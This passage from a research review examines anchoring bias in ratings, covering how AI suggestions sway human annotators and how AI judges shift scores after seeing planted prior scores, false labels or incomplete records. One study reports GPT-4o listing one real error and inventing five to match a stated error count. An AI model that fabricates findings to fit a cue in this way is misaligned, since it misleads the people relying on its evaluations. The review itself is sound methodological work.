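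These results suggest that the previous number can act as an anchor without any relevant content. Part of the effect may come from some people's tendency to press the same key again, since the effect was weaker when Huang and colleagues' participants said their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key. Faces, coins and tilted images are also much simpler than conversations, so a previous chatbot reply could have effects that a previous face does not, such as reminding the worker to check for repeated words.

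### What random ordering cures

Researchers usually put items in random order, but in the translation data each batch had one random order that every worker followed. This makes comparisons between programs roughly fair, because no program's output regularly comes after good or bad translations. Scores for individual translations remain biased, because every worker saw a given translation after the same one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap between scores given after high-scoring translations and those given after low-scoring ones only from 0.18 to 0.12.

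Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend showing the replies to each worker in a separate random order. A reply then follows a good one for some workers and a bad one for others, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average. This works best with many workers, and with three per reply, much of the error may remain.

Giving each rater a separate order may also lower agreement. If everyone has just read the same bad reply, the shared shift in the next score can raise the ICC, as the human replies may have done in the 2020 experiment. With separate orders, the same shift becomes noise and lowers the ICC. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. Each annotator had a different random order, so such shifts may explain some of the disagreement between them.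 The lower ICC would be more accurate, because agreement that depends on a shared order doesn't reflect the replies themselves.

Shuffling has to cover everything whose order could let one score affect the next. If workers rate three replies to each conversation, shuffling only the conversations leaves the replies in the same positions, and one program's reply may always follow another's. If workers always score readability just before coherence, even shuffling all the replies does not stop the readability score from affecting the coherence score.

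Random ordering also can't remove a cue that appears on every screen. If each conversation includes a human reply shown with a score of 100, workers see that number before every rating.

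## AI suggestions shown to human annotators

Researchers who need labelled text now often show annotators an AI's suggestions and ask them to correct any mistakes. A predicted film rating gives people a number to start from, but an AI's suggestion is often a complete answer that they can accept unchanged. Crowd workers accept these suggestions often enough to change a study's results. If researchers then score a model against labels it suggested, the model looks better than it is.

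### Themes suggested by GPT-4

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers on Prolific to label excerpts from group discussions about Covid-19 in New York. The study had 410 workers according to the full paper, but 350 according to the abstract in the conference proceedings. Five workers read each of 200 excerpts and selected any of 20 themes that applied, such as the influence of family and friends or mistrust of vaccines. The themes leave room for interpretation, and workers in a preliminary test agreed only weakly to moderately with one another.

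One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpts, each in a different form: a list headed "Suggested tags:", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", or highlights on the answer form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that workers also chose, with ranges covering the three forms.

| Workers who chose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
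|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

These figures also imply that a single worker must have chosen GPT-4's labels between 30% and 54% of the time without suggestions, and between 65% and 78% with them. The majority vote followed GPT-4 more closely than the average worker did. Majority votes, which researchers use to cancel out individual mistakes, can't cancel an influence that all the workers share.

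With highlighted labels, Schroeder and colleagues found a rise from 8% to 38% in what they call full consensus. This rise shows that more workers agreed with GPT-4, not that they agreed more about everything else, because the two figures match those for GPT-4's own labels and the published formula leaves out any label that GPT-4 did not suggest.

Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 78 or 79 seconds per excerpt with a list and 66 with highlights, compared with 54 without them. Part of the increase may come from a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups answered.

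Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. However, the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the questions could not be used to detect poorer judgement on ambiguous excerpts.

GPT-4 may also have identified themes that the crowd workers had missed. Community workers had labelled quotes from the same discussions. If their labels cover these excerpts, they could help show whether the suggestions informed or misled the crowd workers.

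Two smaller studies differ on how much suggestions change the labels. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same people labelled comments about housing first without and then with an AI's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed. The AI's labels did not change similarly between rounds, so differences between the two rounds' comments are an unlikely cause, although practice could have contributed. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a pilot with 18 people who labelled videos, suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made people more consistent. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without suggestions.

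### A model scored against its own suggestions

Researchers often evaluate a model by comparing its labels with human ones and calculating an F1 score. The score combines the share of the model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model found. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts, and people working independently assign it to 20, of which ten are the same. The F1 score is

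2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50

Now suppose the people see the model's labels first, adopt five that they would not have chosen and drop five of their own. The two sets now share 15 excerpts, and the score is

2 × 15 / (20 + 20) = 0.75

None of the model's labels has changed.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the New York data. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions for another group, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

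The lower scores may not be the true ones. Five workers who often disagree make a noisy standard, and even an excellent model would get a mediocre score against it. The suggestions did not fix that problem, because they replaced some of the workers' disagreement with the model's opinion.

The change can also affect conclusions about the people in the discussions. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied it for second place. The exact count is doubtful. GPT-4 used the label 12 times, so the F1 score between its labels and the workers' 19 could be at most 0.77, but the paper reports 0.81.

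Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested for anchoring bias with parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which other word, and how. Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG, without knowing where it came from. This produced three answer keys. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser analysed correctly according to each key.

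| | Key from a human draft | Key from Turbo's output | Key from RBG's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| RBG | 82.1 | 84.9 | 87.9 |

The parsers were about equally accurate when scored against the human key, but each scored clearly higher than the other when the key was based on its own output. Turbo's error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8%, which removed 39% of its apparent errors. Each parser also scored better against a key based on the other's output than against the human key, because the two made some of the same choices. This could happen with language models too. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other's labels with an average F1 score of 0.62, better than either matched the unassisted workers' labels.

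Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators gave the same part of speech to 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and to 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. In their own test on newspaper sentences, two people working from scratch agreed on 94.8%, and agreement rose to 95.7% after separate reviewers corrected each version. They did not measure agreement between two people who corrected the same parser's output.

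Higher agreement did not guarantee a better key. When the keys for the learners' sentences differed, a fifth student, who did not know their origin, preferred the human one in 57% to 64% of cases. That figure rose to 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the approved answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the answers on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

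The quality comparison is slightly uneven because two people worked on the human key and only one worked on each of the others. Anchoring may also have affected the human key, since its reviewer started from another student's answers. The experiment shows that a parser's mistakes can remain after a person corrects its output, but it doesn't show that correcting parser output gives worse results for the same amount of human work.

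### Marked errors and a human score

A suggestion can also leave the final rating to the annotator. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program based on GPT-4 highlighted possible errors in English–German translations and labelled each one minor or major. Professional translators corrected the highlights and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. Others did the same task without the program's highlights.

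| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the annotator's own later scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Time per segment fell by only about 10%. The paper emphasises the larger drop in time per marked error, from 71 seconds to 31, but most of the extra marks came from the program.

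Ratings were about five points lower with the highlights, which contained no score. If the two sets of translators were comparable, the difference is an effect of showing a cue without a score, which the experiment with four reference translations could not measure. But the highlights are not a purely textual cue, because their number and severity also suggest how low the score should be.

Zouhar and colleagues argue that uncritical acceptance of the AI's highlights cannot explain why the rankings of translation programs were more consistent, because the translators chose the scores themselves. But they could still have relied on the highlights when choosing. All the translators saw the same highlights, including those who repeated their work two months later, so the higher correlations could come from shared errors as well as better judgement. The assisted scores also matched a separate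 set of expert annotations more closely than the unassisted scores did, which is better evidence of improved judgement.

To test for over-reliance, the researchers damaged some translations without highlighting the damage. In one, the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting became "squirrels are never". Translators with highlights marked the damage more often than those without (71% compared with 56%), so the highlights did not stop them from reading the rest. But they scored the damaged version below the original less often (76% compared with 86%). The paper reports an overall improvement from 65% to 69%, which matches the average of three checks and does not show the decline in the score-based check.

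Unmarked errors test only whether people notice what an AI missed. To test whether they also reject its false alarms, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, added false error marks to one document in each of two language pairs. Professional translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators account for much of this. The median rates were 8.8% and 13.5%, while one translator kept 78.8%.

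The same study also found that translators who started from an AI's error marks generally agreed better with reviewed human annotations than translators who started without any. Those human annotations did not start from the AI's marks, so a shared suggestion cannot explain the improvement. The translators were also fairly critical of the AI's marks. Without knowing who had made the marks, they kept about 48% of the AI's unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of a colleague's and over 80% of their own.

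### Evidence, verdicts and confidence numbers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to rating chatbot replies. Prolific workers checked whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict, or a number for its confidence. The main analysis used 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was low. The AI was correct on 60% of them, while unassisted workers averaged 69%.

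Workers who saw search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, improved from 71% to 79% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they scored 64%, compared with 61.5% without help. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers where it was wrong.

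The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Showing workers evidence raised their overall accuracy to 73% (p = 0.023), but this was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons. One such result could easily occur by chance. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

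Some groups differed only in whether they saw the confidence number. Among workers who saw the verdict and full explanation, accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly was 86% without the number and 84% with it, so the number seems to have added little. Among workers who saw no explanation, a wrong verdict significantly reduced accuracy relative to unassisted workers when the number accompanied it (p = 0.042), but not when the verdict appeared alone. These two groups were not tested against each other, so the results do not show that the number made people more compliant. The number also described the AI's certainty, not the quality of the reply, and a low number is a reason to trust the verdict less.

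*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested suggestions that were numbers. 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas emission figures, labeled "according to the AI", against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the correct answers. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules. They may be even less likely to correct a wrong coherence score, since they have no table to check it against.

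Workers also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct value themselves. This made them miss more errors but also wrongly reject fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not clearly fall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. People who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Because everyone saw a suggestion, the experiment can't show how much the numbers changed workers' answers overall.

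### The same suggestion in different forms

These studies differ in what they showed people and what they asked them to enter.

| | Suggestion | Annotator's answer | Same content in different forms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Theme labels | Theme labels | Yes |
| Berzak and colleagues | Grammatical structure | Corrected structure | No |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Highlighted errors | Corrected errors and a score | No |
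| Riley and colleagues | Highlighted errors with categories | Corrected errors | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning, verdict, confidence | Verdict on accuracy | No, the content varied |
| Beck and colleagues | A number from a table | Correct or incorrect, sometimes a new number | No |

Only Schroeder and colleagues kept the suggestions the same and changed how they were displayed. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the labels were highlighted, and the lowest figure for a list was 28%. The published test compares highlights with no suggestions, so it doesn't establish that highlights influence workers more than lists do. They also call the highlighted labels "pre-filled". If the boxes were already ticked, workers could accept a suggestion by doing nothing, so either the lower effort or the visual emphasis could explain a difference.

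Adding "from AI" to the heading did not notably change how helpful workers found the list or how fast they worked. All three forms used words, so the comparison cannot show whether a numerical suggestion would have been stronger.

### Ratings made before seeing the AI's answer

Some recent studies avoid the problem by hiding the AI's answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work without seeing an AI judge's scores for it or knowing which model helped produce it. The evaluators in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) also worked without seeing the automated verdict. They agreed with an AI judge on 80% and 73% of 60 cases, but the kappas were only 0.44 and 0.15. Hiding the AI's answers is a fairer test of an AI judge than having people approve answers they have seen, although the results are less favorable to the judge.

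Annotators work more slowly when they can't see an AI's suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked an AI's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels for the next 160 texts. With two annotators and so few texts, the small fall is weak evidence that the labels had little influence.

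*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise where annotators judge a text before seeing the AI's answer. The AI can still point out clues they missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. Someone rating chatbot replies could likewise score a reply, read an AI's critique and then score the reply again. The first score would be independent of the critique, and the difference between the two scores would show how far the rater's judgment shifted after the critique.

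## AI judges given an earlier score: a three-condition test

Language models now do much of the rating that researchers used to pay crowd workers for. The models are cheaper and faster, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists dialogue among the tasks they score.

These AI judges often see an earlier score too. For example, when a program keeps revising an answer until it is good enough, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous version's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether such a score changes the next rating. Unlike the 2020 human experiment, which added a text and a number together, their experiment includes a condition with a phrase and no number.

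### Three prompts for the same answer

GPT-5.2 wrote answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any answers that were clearly excellent or poor. Eight other models then scored each answer from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. The answers stayed the same, but the judges saw them with three different prompts:

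- Plain prompt: the task, the answer and a scoring guide.
- Revision prompt: the same, plus a phrase that marks the answer as a revision.
- Score prompt: the same phrase, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, so the scores contained no information about the answer, but the prompt presented each one to the judges as a real evaluation. All the scores were below 4 because a program that revises answers normally stops once the judge accepts an answer.

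Let P, R and S be a judge's average scores with the plain, revision and score prompts. The total effect then splits into two differences:

S − P = (R − P) + (S − R)

R − P is the effect of the phrase. S − R is the effect of everything else in the score prompt.

Each model scored each answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Of the resulting 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score. Kapetanovic and colleagues based their confidence intervals on the variation between the 20 tasks, not between calls, because a hundred scores for one answer are little evidence about other answers, just as 300 ratings from one worker are little evidence about other workers.

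### The total effect by model

The table shows the difference between the score prompt and the plain prompt. The last column is the change in the share of ratings that reached 4, in percentage points.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
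| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, although for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell most, but its wide interval means the drop varied a lot between tasks. Model size does not explain the differences, since the smallest of the three Llama models reacted most and the middle one least. Temperature also made little difference.

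The type of task mattered more. The average drop was only 0.05 for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types. The judges may have had firmer evidence when they could check code for faults, but the study did not test this.

Scores close to 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which alone could produce a drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and answer with a plain average between 3 and 4.5. Fifty of them still showed a drop, and the average change was −0.227.

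### The phrase by itself

Kapetanovic and colleagues plot the effect of the phrase for each model and describe the effect of the full score prompt as generally larger. They give exact figures for two tests of GPT-4.1. In one, GPT-4.1 rated a piece of creative writing at 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.358 with the score prompt. The split is

−0.642 = −0.200 + (−0.442)

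so the phrase accounts for about 31% of the drop. The researchers picked this answer because the total effect on it was large, and the proportions may be different for other answers.

The other test used 222 messages that an older program had mislabelled in a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. GPT-4.1 labelled each one as compliant, drifting or prohibited. It corrected 48 of the errors with the plain prompt, 51 when a phrase marked the task as a revision, and 25 when the prompt included both the phrase and the old label. The phrase alone did no measurable harm here, so the drop came from adding the old label. That label is a word, so an AI judge's anchor doesn't have to be a number. It is also a complete answer that the judge can copy, like the AI suggestions that human annotators accept.

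### Did the size of the earlier score matter?

If a judge moves part of the way towards an earlier score, a score of 1.0 should lower its rating more than a score of 3.9. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues returned to the piece of creative writing and gave GPT-4.1 earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible first digit of its score. With the plain prompt, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. Adding any of the four earlier scores raised the probability of "4" to almost 100%. The researchers call this response "threshold-like" because including an earlier score had a large effect, but the value of that score hardly mattered.

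However, the first digit is a coarse measure. The average of 4.358 shows that GPT-4.1 was using decimals. If its ratings had risen from 4.1 after an earlier score of 1.0 to 4.6 after one of 3.9, the first digit would have been 4 every time. The published slopes describe digit probabilities, so they do not rule out a moderate effect of the earlier score's size on the ratings.

The size of the earlier score clearly did matter when GPT-4.1 rated one of the summaries. Its average fell from 4.245 to 3.817 with the score prompt, and each additional point in the earlier score raised the rating by 0.267. This is in the same range as the 0.17 to 0.35 for people who saw predicted ratings of television programmes and jokes. The four earlier scores averaged 2.475, so a judge that moves 26.7% of the way towards them should lower its rating by

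0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) = 0.47

The observed drop was 0.43. For this summary, a simple pull towards the number is enough to explain the result.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision information. The slope fell from 0.267 to −0.007, so the size of the earlier score no longer made a difference. But the total drop stayed about the same, at 0.457 compared with 0.429 before. The warning raised GPT-4.1's ratings by similar amounts with both prompts, so the gap between them remained. Comparing only high and low earlier scores would have suggested that the warning removed the bias, but ratings were still lower than with the plain prompt.

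An instruction to reason step by step made the bias worse, with a total drop of 0.633 and a slope of 0.506. These figures all come from one model and one summary. The warning worked better on labels. On 219 messages that the older program had labelled correctly, a false label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the false label.

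### Why the number is still not isolated

S − R may include more than the effect of the number, because the score prompt also adds an attempt number and arranges the information differently. A judge that reads "Attempt: 4" may infer that three earlier versions failed. The words "Prior score" could also have an effect whatever number follows them, because a judge may infer from them that someone has already evaluated the answer and sent it back.

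Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore write that the difference does not isolate the effect of the score, and that isolating it would require a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number. For example, two prompts could have the same layout and contain the same number, 2.7, labeled as the prior score in one and as the file format version in the other. If both prompts lowered the ratings equally, the meaning of the number would not matter. If only the one with the prior score did, the judge would be treating the score as evidence about the answer. Experiments with human raters need the same control.

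Earlier scores above the judge's own rating would also help. A pull towards the number should raise the rating, whereas a judge that has only become stricter with revised work should still lower it. This comparison was not possible because the study had no earlier scores of 4 or more.

An older experiment on AI judges, like the 2020 experiment on people, can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave judges a reference answer with a score from 1 to 5 attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give similar scores to the answers they were rating. But other AI models had written each reference answer to deserve its score, so the text and the number always changed together. Agreement with human ratings was highest when the reference answer had a 5, so showing a text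 and a score together can also make a judge more accurate.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet both have successors, which may react differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge with a newer version can raise or lower its scores.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, separated the effect of a phrase from that of a number more cleanly than the three-prompt study did. Six models looked for errors in 123 passages by learners of English. One prompt asked whether the text had errors, another stated that it did, and a third gave the exact number of errors. The last two differed only in the words that gave the number. The table shows how far, on average, the counts from three of the models were from the reference count.

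| | Asked whether there are errors | Told that there are errors | Told the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | +7.89 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | +2.67 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.75 | −2.74 | −2.83 |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number had a far larger effect than the phrase. When Yang raised the stated number of errors by four, from two too few to two too many, GPT-5.4's error count rose by 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by only 0.1. The older GPT-4o reached a false total of six for one passage by listing one real error and inventing five. But the prompt presented the number as a fact about the text, so a model that repeats it may be following instructions. Yang acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this from anchoring.

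*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) has the closest test to an irrelevant-number control. Models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number about 1.5 times too high or too low. Jhang described the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. The results are on an index where 0 means that the number has no effect on the model's answer and 1 means that the answer changes in full proportion to it. For numbers described as random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average values, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored about 0.95.

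This is encouraging for the newer models, but the number may have had little effect because they could already answer the questions. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the formal tests of anchoring for it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Resistance to anchoring on factual questions may therefore not carry over to ratings of coherence.

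Newer judges also respond to cues that don't include a score. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges could read summaries of the old and new standards, and in some conditions they also saw a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

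| | No record | Record | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning worked much better here, at least for three of the judges, than the one that told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. But it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that were still in force, as many as without any record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges had probably gone back to relying on the texts rather than learned to weigh the record against them.

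The safest remedy is to keep the earlier score out of both the judge's prompt and the steps before it. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge looking for illegal Bitcoin transactions followed a risk score they had inserted. Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem, because another AI agent had already seen it when gathering the evidence.

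### What the study can show about human raters

The three-prompt design would work with crowd workers, and it suggests two effects to look for in them. A phrase with no number may lower ratings, and the presence of an earlier score may affect ratings separately from its size. To detect both, researchers need a group that sees no cue as well as groups that see high and low numbers.

The size of the effect in AI judges can't be used to estimate its size in crowd workers. Claude-4.5-Sonnet lowered its ratings by 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by almost nothing, and there is no reason to think that either resembles a typical crowd worker. The failure of a warning with GPT-4.1 also doesn't show that people would ignore one.

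Similar results from AI judges and crowd workers would not mean that the causes were similar. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the question about African countries, along with similar questions, with six small, older models. The answers mostly shifted towards the anchor, but Valencia-Clavijo warns that this does not show that the models share people's thought processes. People who know part of an answer typically rely on an anchor in part, whereas gpt-oss-120b either ignored it or almost copied it. An AI judge also starts each call afresh, while a crowd worker remembers earlier replies and the scores they gave them.

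The earlier score also differed from the 100 in magnitude estimation because it was for a version of the same answer and the judges didn't have to use it. None of the three prompts contained a model answer, so the study can't show whether the human reply or the 100 raised the crowd workers' ratings in 2020.

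## An experiment that separates the number from the text

Because Santhanam and colleagues always showed the human reply and the number 100 together, a new experiment would have to show each without the other. In comparable experiments on estimates of weight, height and price, psychologists found that a number's digits, its unit and the thing it describes can each affect people's answers, so a study of chatbot ratings has to control all three.

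### The same distance in metres and kilometres

In *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, Wong and Kwong (2000) found that people who saw the anchor 7300 m gave higher numerical estimates than people who saw 7.3 km, though the two mean the same thing. In a second experiment, 228 acted as a high anchor for some questions and a low one for others, depending on the size of the number people had to estimate. A third experiment included anchors with negative signs, and the size of the number affected estimates but the sign did not. Wong and Kwong concluded that people hold an anchor in short-term memory as a bare number with a sign or unit attached.

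Wong and Kwong also used this idea to reinterpret an earlier result, described in *The Effects of Anchor-Based Semantic Priming on Judgmental Anchoring* (Sleeth-Keppler, 2004). People compared the average temperature in Antarctica with −20 or −50 degrees Celsius and then estimated the average temperature in Hawaii. Those who had seen −50 gave higher estimates. The original explanation was that thinking about extreme cold made people correct in the other direction. Wong and Kwong proposed a simpler one, that people remembered 50 or 20 without the minus sign, and the larger number led to higher estimates. But when people estimated the temperature in Antarctica, −20 led to higher estimates than −50, so the digits alone cannot explain both results.

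### The same weight in pounds and tons

Frederick and Mochon reported in 2012 that an anchor affects answers in its own unit but not in a different one. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) describes one of their studies, in which some people estimated the weight of a blue whale before that of a giraffe. Those who estimated the whale in pounds gave higher estimates for the giraffe, also in pounds, than people who had not thought about a whale. Estimating the whale in tons made no difference. If the whale had made the giraffe seem heavier, the unit should not have mattered. Frederick and Mochon therefore attributed the effect to scale distortion, a change in how people use the numbers.

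Harris and Speekenbrink repeated the study with an elephant and also asked some participants whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. The table shows the average estimates from 835 Mechanical Turk workers.

| Before estimating the giraffe's weight | Average estimate (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,131 |
| Elephant in pounds | 1,488 |
| Elephant in tons | 1,065 |
| Elephant in pounds, then the comparison | 1,593 |
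| Elephant in tons, then the comparison | 1,588 |

The result matched Frederick and Mochon's when the comparison was left out, but the unit no longer mattered when it was included. The median guess for the elephant was 3 tons, so a pull towards the number alone, regardless of its unit, would have lowered the estimates for the giraffe.

Some people may have converted the tons to pounds, in which case scale distortion could still explain the result. To rule this out, Harris and Speekenbrink had people compare a giraffe's weight with a wolf's and then estimate the giraffe's height. The average estimate was 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet without the wolf. A third experiment with random weights was less clear, because estimates fell after both a low weight and a very high one, though the fall after the high weight was not statistically significant.

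These results mean that a text could anchor chatbot ratings without any number, provided that workers compare the replies with it. Placing a human reply at the top of the screen encourages workers to make that comparison.

A later study by Mochon and Frederick suggests the opposite. Harris and Speekenbrink report that participants said whether a camera costs more or less than one of four items, then estimated the camera's price. The items included batteries, which cost about $6 in shops, and a washing machine, which cost about $900.

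| Compared with | Average estimate for the camera |
|---|---|
| $6 | $164 |
| A pack of AA batteries | $158 |
| $900 | $376 |
| A washing machine | $189 |

The explicit $900 more than doubled the estimate relative to $6, while the washing machine had no significant effect relative to the batteries. If a human reply works like the washing machine, its score causes most of the anchoring. Harris and Speekenbrink tentatively suggest that people were unsure what a washing machine costs, which weakened the comparison. Chatbot raters can read the whole human reply, but they may be just as unsure what score it deserves.

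### A number and a phrase, apart and together

The closest precedent for the design chatbot researchers need is an experiment in Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021), *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* The researchers randomly assigned 242 people in Japan to seven groups. Six groups saw a number, a phrase or both, and the seventh saw neither. Everyone then estimated the average weight of Czech men. The table gives the median estimates in kilograms.

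| Shown first | Heavy version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone (150 or 25) | 70 | 70 |
| Phrase alone ("a very heavy person" or "a very light person") | 70 | 68 |
| Phrase and number | 72.5 | 60 |
| Neither | 70 | 70 |

The last row is a single group, shown twice for comparison. Heavy and light versions differed significantly only when the number and the phrase appeared together. In the light versions, the number and phrase together lowered estimates by more than the sum of their separate effects (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The heavy versions showed no such interaction. Onuki and colleagues concluded that anchoring requires both a number and a meaning.

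The evidence does not fully support the conclusion that a phrase alone has no effect. The p-value for the phrase's effect was 0.079 after correction for three comparisons, and would be about 0.026 without it. The effect size was 0.28, just below the 0.30 that the researchers had planned to detect, and each group had about 30 people. A phrase may well have a modest effect that this experiment was too small to establish.

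In an earlier experiment with 666 people, Onuki, Honda and colleagues found a similar pattern (*Do different anchors generate the equivalent anchoring effect?*, 2018). Comparing the Brandenburg Gate with "height 150 m" or "height 25 m" had a large effect, above 0.50 on the same scale, on estimates of its height. Neither a width of 150 m, nor the number alone, nor the phrase "a very tall gate" had a significant effect. But Sleeth-Keppler still found anchoring when he kept the number the same and changed what people compared with it. In another of his studies, words related to an anchor were enough to produce a similar effect.

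The cues in these experiments differ from those in the 2020 study. The 150 had no stated meaning, whereas workers in the 2020 study knew that the 100 was a score for a reply. "A very heavy person" is much vaguer than a complete human reply. The results therefore do not predict how the chatbot experiment would turn out, but they show why it has to measure the interaction between the number and the text as well as their separate effects.

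### Why magnitude estimation complicates the test

In magnitude estimation, changing the reference value from 100 to 200 should double every rating. Higher ratings are therefore not evidence of bias in an experiment that tests the number's effect this way.

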